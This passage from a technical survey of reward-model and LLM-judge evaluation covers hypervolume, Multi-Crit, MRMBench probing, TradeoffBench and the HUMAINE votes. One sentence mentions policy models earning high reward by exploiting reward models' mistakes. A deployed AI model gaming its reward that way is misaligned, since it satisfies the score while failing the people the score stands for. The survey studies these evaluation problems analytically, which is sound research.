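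Li and Yao propose a measure, the dominance move, that needs neither a reference point nor weights. It is the smallest total improvement that would let one set match or beat every result in the other. A would have to move from (0.80, 0.80) to (1, 1), a total of 0.40. B would have to raise one accuracy from 0.55 to 0.80, an improvement of 0.25. B is therefore ahead on this measure, although it has no setting that suits someone who needs 75% on both.

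### Hypervolume over a policy model's rewards

Other researchers use hypervolume to evaluate policy models, so their figures measure something different. In *Panacea*, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained a single policy model that takes weights for helpfulness and harmlessness as an extra input. They tried eleven pairs of weights, scored the answers with a separate reward model for each criterion, and calculated the hypervolume from the average scores. Their method reached 915 with a Llama 1 model, compared with 517 for a method that trains one model per criterion and blends their parameters.

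These areas have no natural maximum because reward scores have no fixed scale. Zhong and colleagues multiplied their own reward models' outputs by five to match a public one. Multiplying both scores and the reference point by five makes an area 25 times as large. Bradley-Terry scores also have no natural zero, so a different reference point would change both areas, 915 and 517, and their ratio.

Zhong and colleagues also trained policy models with DPO and measured how accurately they scored labelled pairs. With the same Llama 1 model, the hypervolumes were 0.322 for their method and 0.319 for the blended specialists. The large advantage their method had in reward scores almost disappeared on this measure. Both the training method and the measure changed, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

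Adding criteria makes hypervolumes smaller even if the model is no worse. A policy model that guessed on ten criteria, with an accuracy of 0.5 on each, would have a hypervolume of 0.5 to the power of ten, or about 0.001, measured from zero. In another experiment by Zhong and colleagues, which used training losses, their method's hypervolume fell from 0.50 with three criteria to 0.12 with ten.

To check whether the policy model followed the requested weights, Zhong and colleagues averaged the weighted sum of the two rewards over all the settings. Their method scored 14.27 and the blended specialists scored 11.26. But this average also rises if every reward increases by the same amount, so it mixes how well the model follows the weights with general quality. Hong and colleagues' calibration error avoids this problem because it compares each result with a specific target.

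A large area computed from rewards shows that the policy model can earn high scores, though possibly by exploiting the reward models' mistakes. An area computed from accuracies involves no trained policy model and is large when a reward model agrees with existing labels.

Hong and colleagues used ICRM to train a policy model, but only for mathematics. They gave ICRM eight examples, each pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one, and used its scores to train Qwen2.5-1.5B. In an early version of their paper, they reported 45.4% on MATH500, a set of maths problems, compared with 45.0% for training with an exact answer checker and 44.6% with an ordinary reward model. In the later version, they report a lead of more than 2.5 points over the checker.

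For this training, Hong and colleagues combined ICRM's two outputs into one score, softplus(s) × u, which can rank answers differently from the utilities alone. An answer with a utility of 1.0 and a softplus value of 1 scores 1.0, while one with a utility of 0.8 and a softplus value of 2 scores 1.6. The first answer ranks higher in the accuracy tests, but the second would get more reward in training. High accuracy on the safety subsets therefore does not guarantee that the training score would rank those answers correctly, and the maths experiment did not test that score on refusals.

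## Multi-Crit: a separate verdict for each criterion

ICRM infers its standard from examples, whereas a developer using an LLM judge can name a criterion and ask which of two answers is better on it. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tests whether judges can do this when different criteria favour different answers. The questions are about images, so the judges are models that take both images and text, but the three metrics would work for any pair of answers with a label for each criterion.

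### Finding pairs that conflict

The prompts are either open-ended, such as requests for captions, or reasoning problems in maths, science, coding and visual puzzles. Eleven models supplied the answers, which gave 3,538 pairs. Xiong and colleagues then removed the easy ones. They mostly kept pairs in which one answer was 0.7 to 1.4 times as long as the other. For reasoning problems, they kept a pair only if both final answers were right or both were wrong, so that correctness alone could not decide every criterion. Finally, they asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which answer was better overall, and dropped the pairs on which all three agreed, leaving 707 pairs.

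Nine doctoral students in computer science compared the answers on one criterion at a time. For open-ended tasks, the criteria were completeness, visual grounding (use of details visible in the image), factuality, expressiveness and clarity. For reasoning tasks, they were visual grounding, logic, factuality, exploration of alternatives, and efficiency. Three students judged each item, and Multi-Crit kept a label only if all three agreed, or if two agreed and the third called a tie. Agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 on open-ended tasks and 0.81 on reasoning tasks (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

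In one item, the user asks for a description of a comic panel for a blind listener that doesn't mention the white name labels added to the picture. One answer follows the instruction. The other mentions the labels and describes more of the picture, but gets the shirt colours wrong. The students preferred the first answer for completeness and factuality, and the second for visual grounding.

The finished benchmark has 425 prompts, 299 open-ended and 126 reasoning, with 1,425 human judgements, each on a single criterion. At least two criteria conflict in 315 of the prompts, with 782 conflicting pairs in total. Xiong and colleagues deliberately favoured prompts with conflicts, so these counts don't measure how common conflicts are in ordinary use.

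### Three metrics on one item

The metrics are

pluralistic accuracy = prompts with every criterion right / all prompts

trade-off sensitivity = conflict prompts where the judge's verdicts differ on some conflicting pair of criteria / all conflict prompts

conflict matching rate = conflicting pairs of criteria with both verdicts right / all conflicting pairs of criteria

Suppose a user asks a model to describe a photo of a market stall. Answer A lists everything on the stall but adds a cat that isn't there. Answer B leaves out half the vegetables but is accurate and easier to follow. People prefer A for completeness and B for factuality and clarity. There are therefore two conflicting pairs: completeness and factuality, and completeness and clarity.

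| Judge | Completeness | Factuality | Clarity | Criteria right | Pluralistic accuracy | Trade-off sensitivity | Conflict matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches people | A | B | B | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Wrong on clarity | A | B | A | 2 of 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| One score per answer | B | B | B | 2 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 2 |
| Reverses everything | B | A | A | 0 of 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 of 2 |

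An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, so it always gets zero on trade-off sensitivity and conflict matching, however good that score is. A multi-objective reward model could do better.

Guessing gives a conflict matching rate of only 25%, since two coin flips must both come out right, but it scores much higher on trade-off sensitivity. A judge passes a conflict prompt on that metric whenever its verdicts are not all the same, and K coin flips all agree with probability 2/2^K. Guessing therefore passes 50% of the time with two criteria, 75% with three and 94% with five. Low trade-off sensitivity means that a judge often gives the same verdict on every criterion, but a high value could come from guessing.

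Pluralistic accuracy falls quickly as the number of criteria grows. A judge that is right 70% of the time on each criterion, with independent errors, gets all three of three criteria right 34% of the time and all four of four right 24% of the time. At 3.3 criteria, the average for open-ended prompts, it gets them all right about 30% of the time.

### Results for 25 judges

Xiong and colleagues tested 25 models, all from 2025 or earlier, asking each about one criterion at a time. The table shows some of their results in per cent. The last two rows are calculated from the make-up of the benchmark.

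| Judge | Open-ended: pluralistic | Trade-off | Conflict matching | Reasoning: pluralistic | Trade-off | Conflict matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 32.8 | 64.6 | 43.1 | 53.2 | 83.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4o | 31.4 | 66.0 | 44.9 | 41.3 | 84.4 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5 | 29.8 | 62.6 | 38.5 | 45.2 | 78.9 | 56.6 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 30.4 | 64.1 | 33.7 | 37.3 | 75.2 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.4 | 36.1 | 17.3 | 16.7 | 66.1 | 25.6 |
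| R1-Reward-7B | 17.7 | 45.6 | 20.4 | 19.0 | 62.4 | 24.6 |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 18.1 | 16.5 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 22.0 | 13.2 |
| Guessing | about 10 | 63–80 | 25 | about 10 | 64–82 | 25 |
| Best possible with one score per answer | 31.1 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 | 0 | 0 |

o4-mini had the best pluralistic accuracy, at 32.8% on open-ended tasks and 53.2% on reasoning. The open-ended figure is close to what we would expect from its average accuracy of 69.7% on single criteria. If errors at that rate were independent, pluralistic accuracy would be about 30%.

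A judge can also reach about the same figure without separating the criteria. On 93 of the 299 open-ended prompts, the labels all favour the same answer. A reward model with one score per answer could get those 93 right and miss every conflict, which would give it a pluralistic accuracy of 31.1%. Only three of the 25 judges scored higher. On reasoning, the same strategy could reach only 13.5%, so o4-mini must have resolved many conflicts there.

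Conflict matching is more informative. If errors were independent, a judge with accuracy p on single criteria would match about p² of the conflicts. For o4-mini on reasoning, p² is 65%, almost exactly the rate it achieved. InternVL3.5-38B would match 42% of the open-ended conflicts under this assumption, but it matched only 34%, which suggests that its preference on one criterion carried over to others. Several small models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, for the same reason.

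No judge led on every criterion. In the open-ended tasks, GPT-5 scored 75.7% on factuality but 58.6% on expressiveness, while GPT-4o scored 65.8% and 76.2%. A developer who mainly wants to avoid invented details would choose a different judge from one who wants lively writing.

### Training on overall verdicts

R1-Reward and UnifiedReward are versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained further on overall preferences. With this training, UnifiedReward's pluralistic accuracy on open-ended tasks rose from 9.4% to 18.1%, but its conflict matching rate halved. It gave the same verdict on every criterion in 83.5% of the conflict prompts. Repeating one verdict helps when one answer is better on every criterion, which probably explains why pluralistic accuracy rose while conflict matching fell.

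R1-Reward improved on all three open-ended metrics, but its trade-off sensitivity and conflict matching fell slightly on reasoning. Both judges improved on visual grounding. Training on overall preferences seems to have helped them notice what is in the picture more than judge each criterion separately.

Reasoning before the verdict helped small models. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B matched 51.3% of the conflicts in the reasoning tasks, compared with 19.2% for the ordinary version. At 32 billion parameters, the gain was only 4.6 points. Majority voting over repeated runs raised o4-mini's pluralistic accuracy by four or five points on both kinds of task, but had inconsistent effects on most other models.

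### Asking about all the criteria at once

Judging each criterion separately takes many calls, so Xiong and colleagues also asked four judges for all the verdicts in one response. GPT-4o's conflict matching rate fell from 44.9% to 26.4% on open-ended tasks and from 55.2% to 34.5% on reasoning, while GPT-5's rose by five points on both types of task. o4-mini's pluralistic accuracy on open-ended tasks rose from 32.8% to 36.8% even though its conflict matching rate fell.

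Psychologists call this kind of carry-over the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences separate ratings. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reports that LLM judges often conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives its judges one criterion at a time in the main runs.

People show the halo effect too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in 12 LLM judges of student essays as the correlation between scores for different criteria after adjusting for overall quality. The correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. For human raters, it was close to zero on one set of essays and around 0.26 on another. However, the judges and the people scored different essays on different criteria, and the result reversed in a further check that used the same essays and criteria for both.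 LLM judges are therefore not clearly more prone to the halo effect than people.

### Criteria in text-only tests

Several text-only benchmarks also test judgements on a stated criterion. PrincipleBench, from *RLBFF* (2025), has 487 samples that test whether reward models follow principles such as clarity. All three annotators agreed on each label. In RABench, from *RewardAnything* (2025), models score lists of answers under a written principle. Ordinary reward models that do well on RM-Bench often struggle on RABench because they learned a fixed standard that the principle may contradict. In *ProfBench* (2025), judges decide whether an answer meets each item in a professional's checklist. The macro-F1 score gives equal weight to "met" and "not met".

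Accuracy or F1 on single criteria doesn't measure whether a judge gets both sides of a conflict right. Conflict matching does, and it could be added to any dataset that labels the same pair on several criteria, such as PKU-SafeRLHF. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) covers a different problem, in which criteria conflict and the rubric has no rule for choosing between them.

### MRMBench: looking for criteria inside a reward model

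An ordinary reward model can't answer a question about one criterion, but its internal description of an answer may still contain the information. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, built MRMBench to find out. As in the BiasReducer study, h is the list of numbers in that description, and w is the list of weights that turns it into a score. Huo and colleagues froze the model and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a label from h with weights of its own, learned from labelled answers:

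probe's value for label k = h · v_k

Six probes measure harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and each is trained on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 single answers. The labels for harmlessness come from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the rest come from HelpSteer. The easy version has two labels per criterion, such as "correct" and "incorrect", and the hard version has three.

In Huo and colleagues' full results, URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B ranked in the top six of 35 models, including ties, on all six criteria in both versions. This casts doubt on their conclusion that no reward model ranks high on every criterion. A bigger problem is that some of the scores may contain almost no information. The table shows percentage accuracies on the easy version.

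| Criterion | Training answers with the commonest label | RM-Gemma-2B | OpenLLaMA-3B reward model | URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 53 | 54.5 | 54.5 | 87.5 |
| Helpfulness | 58 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 74.7 |
| Correctness | 60 | 74.5 | 74.5 | 75.6 |
| Coherence | 68 | 72.5 | 72.7 | 72.6 |
| Complexity | 87 | 90.9 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
| Verbosity | 75 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 82.2 |

RM-Gemma-2B and the OpenLLaMA model are built on different language models but score almost the same on all six criteria, most likely because both sets of probes nearly always predict the most common label. If so, always predicting that label would average about 74% on the easy version. URM averages 80.6%, and almost all of its advantage would come from harmlessness, where it would beat the constant guess by 33 points. It would lead by three points on helpfulness, one on correctness, and not at all on the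 other three criteria.

UltraRM-13B's six scores closely match the same constant guesses in a different order, so someone probably entered them in the wrong columns. That would explain its apparent 18-point lead on coherence, with 90.9%. Computing accuracy separately for each label and then averaging would fix the underlying problem, because a constant guess would then score 50% on every criterion. Despite these weaknesses, MRMBench scores correlated strongly with the quality of policy models in Huo and colleagues' own training runs.

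### Whether the score uses what a probe finds

A successful probe shows that h contains information about a criterion, but not that the score depends on that information. Suppose h has two numbers, one for correctness and one for length. A short correct answer is (1, 1) and a long wrong one is (0, 3). With weights of (1, 1), the scores are 2 and 3, so the wrong answer wins. With weights of (0, 1), correctness has no effect on the score. In both cases, a probe that used only the first number would identify the correct answer every time. A policy model trained on either score would learn to write long answers.

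The same objection applies to a method that Huo and colleagues use to explain individual scores. They measure how close h is to the typical values for each criterion, and treat closeness as a sign that the score relies on that criterion. But closeness depends only on h, and would be the same if every weight in w were zero. The method did help filter training samples. When they skipped samples far from all the typical values, the policy model's win rate rose from 57.3% to 62.5%, while skipping the same number at random lowered it to 54.3%.

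In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) separate three claims: that a probe can find the information, that changing the model's activations changes its verdict, and that the model used that information to reach its verdict. They found evidence for the first two across 64 judges and reward models but did not resolve the third.

The clearest result comes from LLMBar, a text benchmark in which the more polished answer is the worse one. Fifty judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, while probes on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%. Length could explain much of this, since always choosing the shorter answer scores about 80%. After the researchers removed length and eight other surface features from the activations, the probes still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when trained on shuffled labels. Similarly, in scalar reward models, readings from a middle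 layer had a rank correlation with human labels 0.2 to 0.3 higher than the final score did.

Changing a judge's activations partway through the network could flip its verdict. But how early in the network this happened was unrelated to how much the judge's probe improved on the verdict. The information that the probe finds may therefore be separate from the place where the verdict forms.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test on single criteria. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 rated 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Probes on a few dozen internal features agreed with expert ratings better than the judge's own score did in seven of eight cases. The useful features differed between criteria by more than random variation between samples would explain, so the judges represent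 the criteria partly separately.

The largest gap was in fluency, where agreement rose from −0.42 to 0.56 for Gemma 3, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rubric may partly explain the gap, because it included formatting problems among the things judges should look for, and all the summaries were in lower case. A judge that followed the rubric literally would disagree with experts who ignored the missing capitals, while a probe trained on the experts' ratings would learn to ignore them too. Haldar and colleagues found that adjusting the judge's reported output with the same expert ratings narrowed but did not close the gap. They describe their evidence as correlational and don't claim that the judges use these features.

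Mukherjee and Sitaram found no such advantage on two tasks in which judges rated one answer at a time against a rubric. They may have missed a real gain because they had only 80 human scores for each task, whereas Haldar and colleagues trained their probes on 1,280 summaries. Another possible explanation is that probes help only when something specific distorts the reported score, such as length on LLMBar or the formatting rule for fluency.

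## TradeoffBench and MultiPref: conflicts that the instructions do not settle

A judge that compares two answers correctly on every criterion still needs a way to combine the results into one verdict. Rubrics, the written criteria that developers give to LLM judges, often don't say how to do this. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues argue that such a rubric doesn't determine a winner when its criteria conflict, so a judge that names one anyway has added a premise about which criteria matter more. They call adding this premise without stating it "silent value completion".

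One example is the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions that walking is free. Answer B briefly recommends one option. Each answer meets two of the rubric's four criteria.

| Criterion | Met by | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |
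| Uses at most 12 words | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Result, A to B** | | 0.70 to 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.70 |

Both weightings fit the rubric, because it lists the criteria and gives no weights. Equal weights would produce a tie.

### When a verdict has support

Pan and colleagues propose that a verdict has support only if every permitted weighting favors the same answer. For each criterion, let x be A's score minus B's, and let w be the weight. With d criteria, A's lead is

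lead = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

A wins if its lead is above zero under every permitted weighting, and B wins if A's lead is below zero under every permitted weighting. Otherwise the judge should defer, meaning it should decline to name a winner. In the campus example, A's lead runs from −0.4 to 0.4, so the judge should defer.

The filing cabinet question shows how a developer can settle a conflict without fixing exact weights. The lock-picking answer has marks of 5 for helpfulness and 2 for caution, and the locksmith answer has 3 and 4. If helpfulness has weight w and caution has weight 1 − w, the lock-picking answer leads by 4w − 2. If the developer permits any w from 0.6 to 0.8, the lead is between 0.4 and 1.2, so the lock-picking answer wins. If the range is 0.4 to 0.6, the lead can be positive or negative, so neither answer wins.

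If the developer permits every set of positive weights, a response wins a comparison only if it dominates the other. Narrowing the range of weights can settle more comparisons but never reverse a verdict, because a response that leads under every weighting in the wider range also leads under every weighting in the narrower one.

### TradeoffBench

TradeoffBench tests whether judges defer when their instructions require it. A program generates 700 simple tasks, such as adding numbers or converting units, and four answers to each. Pairing the answers gives six pairs per task and 4,200 in total. The five criteria are correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. The program can check all five, which leaves little room for dispute about which answer meets which criterion. One answer dominates in 2,566 pairs, the two are equal on every criterion in 289, and the criteria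 conflict in 1,345.

One task is to say whether 66 or 11 is larger. Both answers correctly give 66. The first includes all the required working but adds filler that takes it past the nine-word limit. The second is short but leaves out part of the working, so completeness and brevity favor different answers.

In the main test, the judges saw a list of results, such as "same, A, same, B, same", instead of the answers. They were told to name the dominant answer if there was one, report equality if every entry was "same", and report an undetermined result if the criteria conflicted. The instructions explicitly banned weights, priorities and majority votes.

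Pan and colleagues tested six open-weight models with reasoning turned off. All six judged every dominance and equality pair correctly, but they named forbidden winners in 9% to 81% of the conflicts. The researchers then swapped A and B and checked whether each model still chose the same answer.

| Judge | Conflicts with a forbidden winner | Conflicts with the same winner in both orders |
|---|---|---|
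| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.9% | 0% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10.4% | 7.6% |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 17.6% | 4.6% |
| Phi-4-14B | 22.4% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-9B | 81.1% | 13.1% |

The six judges made 577 choices that stayed the same after the swap, and all of them were for the answer that won more criteria. When both answers won the same number of criteria, no judge's choice stayed the same.

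However, the stable choices make up only 26% of the 2,233 forbidden winners in the original order. On 766 pairs, GLM-4-9B chose the answer in position A in both orders. Mistral named a winner only when the answer with more criteria was also in position A. Most of the forbidden verdicts depended on the order of the answers, so they are poor evidence that the models have stable preferences about trade-offs.

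With yes-or-no criteria, following the majority is the same as giving every criterion equal weight. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) notes that existing rubric-based judges are typically designed to use equal weights. The result still depends on how the developer divides up the criteria. In the campus example, adding the criterion "uses a single sentence" could break the tie in B's favor, although it largely repeats the word limit.

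Models make different assumptions in other tasks. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) gave four models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles that person would prefer. When the ranking did not settle the question, all four models almost always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even if it contained only that item and the other bundle contained 20. They rarely mentioned that this choice relied on an assumption. Offering "not enough information" as an option helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognize such cases, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet also chose that option for questions the ranking did settle.

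### Judges that reason first

Reasoning before the verdict almost eliminated the errors on lists. Pan and colleagues tested three models on all 243 possible lists of five results, in both orders and three formats, with three random seeds. Without reasoning, the models named a forbidden winner in 2,075 of 9,720 judgements of conflicts, compared with two when they reasoned first. With reasoning, they also got every dominance and equality case right, so they were not deferring every time.

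The smaller models had more trouble when they had to read the answers and judge the criteria themselves. On 200 conflicting pairs, each shown in both orders, Qwen3-8B with reasoning named a forbidden winner in 84 of 400 judgments, Qwen3.8-27B in 31, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol in none.

The researchers then gave GPT-6.1-sol the same pairs without a rule for conflicts. It could still report an undetermined result, but it named a winner in 176 of the 400 cases. The table shows how this depended on the number of criteria each answer won.

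| Criteria won by each answer | Cases | Cases with a named winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 148 | 5% |
| 2 and 2 | 24 | 8% |
| 2 and 1 | 156 | 66% |
| 3 and 2 | 6 | 83% |
| 3 and 1 | 42 | 83% |
| 4 and 1 | 24 | 96% |

Whenever one answer won more criteria and GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner, it picked that answer. In 119 of the 176 cases, it listed the conflicting criteria, but its response included no premise for resolving the conflict. In 52 cases, the response included a premise, most often that one answer won more criteria. The other five cases were ambiguous.

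These 176 verdicts broke no instruction, because the prompt asked for an overall assessment and did not ban trade-offs. The 119 are a problem because a reader cannot tell which trade-off produced each verdict. The two versions of the prompt asked for different output formats, so the missing rule may not explain the whole rise from 0 to 176. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports a similar tendency in fact-checking, where LLM judges often pick a side even when the task lets them report that the evidence conflicts.

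### Human ratings in MultiPref

TradeoffBench is artificial, so Pan and colleagues also used MultiPref, which contains human ratings of ordinary answers. Two experts and two crowd workers judged each of its 10,461 preference pairs, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). Every rater compared the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, then gave an overall preference.

The best evidence that criteria alone do not determine a winner comes from 23 of these pairs, where all four raters agreed which answer was better on each criterion but the criteria conflicted. Raters chose opposite overall winners on seven of these pairs. On four of those seven, raters who chose opposite winners had given identical criterion scores, including the strength of each preference. This never happened on the 50 comparable pairs in which one answer dominated or the two were equal.

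A rule for conflicts does not help if the judge does not detect the conflict. On the same 23 pairs, GPT-6.1-sol was instructed to defer on conflicts but named a winner in 16 of 45 valid responses. It applied the rule correctly, but it scored the criteria differently from the raters, so one option dominated the other in pairs that the raters considered conflicts. Qwen3.8-27B named a winner in 35 of 46 responses.

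In a larger test, the researchers removed the LLM judge, applied the dominance rule to each rater's own criterion scores, and compared the result with that rater's overall preference. They then repeated the comparison using the average of the other three raters' criterion scores. On the 2,707 judgements that had a clear overall preference and that the rule could decide with both sets of scores, disagreement rose from 0.6% (16 errors) to 28.8% (780 errors). Using one other rater's scores gave 29.9% on a smaller set, so averaging did not cause the increase.

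None of these decisions needed a trade-off, since under the rule an answer wins only if it dominates the other. The increase therefore comes from disagreement about the criteria, so agreeing on weights would not remove it. The 0.6% may also make the raters look more consistent than they are, because each rater gave both the criterion scores and the overall preference for the same pair and may have adjusted one to fit the other.

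### Declaring partial weights in HUMAINE

HUMAINE is a much larger collection of human votes. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes how 23,404 people in the US and UK talked to two models at once on topics they chose. Participants then picked the better model, or a tie, on task performance, communication style, interaction fluidity, and trust and safety. They also picked an overall winner.

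Pan and colleagues used 30,425 of these comparisons to test what a developer gains by declaring a range of weights. They let each criterion have any weight from 0.2 to 0.4. A model that wins three criteria and loses one always wins overall, because the three it wins have a combined weight of at least 0.6. A model that wins two, loses one and ties on the last may only tie overall, because the two it wins could have a combined weight of 0.4, the same as the one it loses.

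This range decided 756 comparisons beyond the 23,732 that dominance had settled, raising the share decided from 78.0% to 80.5%. The new decisions were less reliable, disagreeing with the participant's overall vote 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for dominance. The table also includes figures, calculated from the published totals, for the comparisons that equal weights would decide but the declared range leaves open.

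| Result on the four criteria | Comparisons | Disagreement with the overall vote |
|---|---|---|
| One model dominates | 23,732 | 0.9% |
| Three criteria against one | 756 | 3.9% |
| Two against one, with one tie | 2,222 | 13.1% |
| Equal numbers on each side, or all tied | 3,715 | No majority |

The percentages exclude comparisons that participants called an overall tie. Disagreement rises as the majority narrows, so a developer who declares more precise weights gets more verdicts but can expect more of them to differ from users' choices.

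The researchers also tried a range that let trust and safety have a weight of up to 0.55. The rule then deferred on the 238 comparisons in which trust and safety alone opposed the other three criteria. The researchers' totals imply that participants sided with trust and safety in about 6% of these cases, compared with 3% when a different criterion opposed the other three. Trust and safety seems to carry somewhat more weight than each of the others, but the other three together still usually outweighed it.

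The table also gives a rough idea of how often people face a conflict. Between 10% and 22% of the HUMAINE comparisons have some criteria favoring each response. Conflicts might be more common on riskier prompts. Petrova and colleagues report that 65% of the votes on trust, ethics and safety were ties, probably because everyday conversations rarely test those qualities.

### What accuracy on conflicting pairs measures

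A reward model can get a conflicting pair wrong by misjudging a criterion, or by judging every criterion correctly but weighing them differently from the people who chose the label. Pairwise accuracy counts both as errors. If a benchmark has conflicting pairs and doesn't state how to weigh the criteria, its accuracy score partly measures agreement with the labelers' own weights.

Suppose every pair in a benchmark sets helpfulness against caution. Each pair has a break-even weight for helpfulness, above which the more helpful answer wins (one half in the filing cabinet example). Suppose these break-even weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the benchmark's authors give helpfulness a weight of 0.6. A reward model that judges both criteria perfectly but gives helpfulness a weight of 0.4 will disagree with the labels on every pair whose break-even weight is between 0.4 and 0.6, so it scores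 80%. Another reward model uses the authors' weights but misjudges the criteria badly enough to get 10% of the pairs wrong. It scores 90%, although it is worse at judging the answers.

Real benchmark labels can imply weights in the same way. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a RewardBench prompt about why a second batch of pancakes browns faster than the first. The first answer explains briefly that the pan is already hot. The second also covers leftover batter or oil and the type of pan. Of 21 LLM judges, 18 found the first answer more concise, and all 21 found that the second explained more. RewardBench labels the second answer as better, which implies that depth outweighs brevity here, but the label does not include a rule for weighing them.

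The implied weights also differ between datasets. Cao and colleagues found that the wordier answer tended to be preferred in Nectar, a dataset with AI-generated labels, and rejected in the benchmark PPE Best-of-K. A judge with a fixed bias for or against length would tend to lose accuracy on one of them.

These differences can affect which judge a developer chooses. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines tasks in which several ratings of the same item can be correct. Common validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for multiple correct ratings.

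The objection is weaker for benchmarks with few real conflicts. RewardBench 2 left out the requests that developers disagree about, and few people would prefer a neatly formatted wrong answer in RM-Bench's maths section. Multi-Crit avoids the problem by labelling each criterion separately. The objection is stronger for RM-Bench's Hard chat pairs, which pair a short accurate answer with a fuller one that contains an error.

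### Whether training needs a winner

Developers can reply that best-of-N sampling has to return one answer and that a policy model usually learns from one score. This is a good reason to choose weights, but not to leave them unstated. Training data can also record that a person could not choose. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, extend the Bradley-Terry formula to four labels: A is better, B is better, the two are equal, or they are incomparable. With two criteria, let δ₁ and δ₂ be A's lead on each, and let s be the standard deviation of these two numbers. Each label gets a score:

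A better: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2

B better: −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2

equal: α

incomparable: γ√2 · s + β

The constants α, β and γ describe how readily the person uses the last two labels. The probability of a label is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four labels' scores.

In the filing cabinet example, the lock-picking answer leads by 2 on helpfulness and trails by 2 on caution, so s is 2. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1, the formula gives "incomparable" a probability of 78%. If the answer led by 2 on both criteria, s would be 0 and "A better" would have a probability of 66%. This lets the reward model learn from the conflict, instead of forcing a label on the pair.

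Drago and colleagues prove that no model that treats conflicts in this way can have a convex training loss, so training may settle on a suboptimal solution. They also assume that the developer knows the number of criteria in advance. The approach produces a reward with several parts and a Pareto frontier of policies, so somebody still has to choose one policy.

### Stating a priority rule

A stated rule can give many conflicting pairs a right answer. For questions answerable from the supplied documents, *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares responses on four criteria in a fixed order: whether the response attempts an answer, whether the documents support it, correctness, and completeness. The first criterion on which two responses differ decides the label. If the question can't be answered from the documents, the response that declines to answer wins.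 A reward model that disagrees with one of these labels has departed from a published standard, so it is fair to call the disagreement an error.

A partial ordering of the criteria can also settle some conflicts. Pan and colleagues calculated that 496 of the 1,345 conflicts in TradeoffBench are settled if correctness counts at least as much as completeness, and completeness at least as much as each of the other three criteria. Equal weights also satisfy this ordering, so all 496 verdicts agree with the majority of criteria. A judge that followed the majority would therefore get them all right, even without being given the ordering.

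Other rules let the weights depend on the prompt. *Pragma-VL* (2026) includes a labelling guide with five pairs of weights for helpfulness and harmlessness, from (1.0, 0.0) for completely harmless requests to (0.0, 1.0) at the other extreme. If caution stands in for harmlessness, the lock-picking answer scores 4.1 and the locksmith answer 3.3 with weights of (0.7, 0.3). With (0.3, 0.7), they score 2.9 and 3.7. The guide makes the trade-off explicit, but the label depends on how risky the labeller thinks the request is.

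*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) uses a language model to set the weights for each prompt. The model compares every pair of criteria to decide which matters more, and a formula converts the results into weights. Developers can inspect these weights before using them, but the weights reflect the model's judgement of importance and still need to be checked against what users want.

### Inferring weights from votes

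Overall human votes might also reveal the weights, which would make a written rule unnecessary. *VRM* (2026) assumes that the preferred answer's scores on each criterion implicitly contain the rater's weights, and trains a reward model to reproduce them. This is doubtful because a winning answer can score highly on a criterion that did not affect the choice. For example, if both answers are completely truthful, truthfulness cannot have decided between them.

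Comparing the two answers is a better way to infer weights. Cao and colleagues had LLM judges compare answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and detail, and fitted a separate set of weights to the labels of each of 17 datasets. On pairs not used for fitting, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, with gains for all 21 judges. The gain was 4.0 points without RM-Bench, where style differences made the labels unusually easy to predict. Votes and benchmark labels contain information about weights, but predictions from the fitted weights still disagreed with more than a quarter of the labels.

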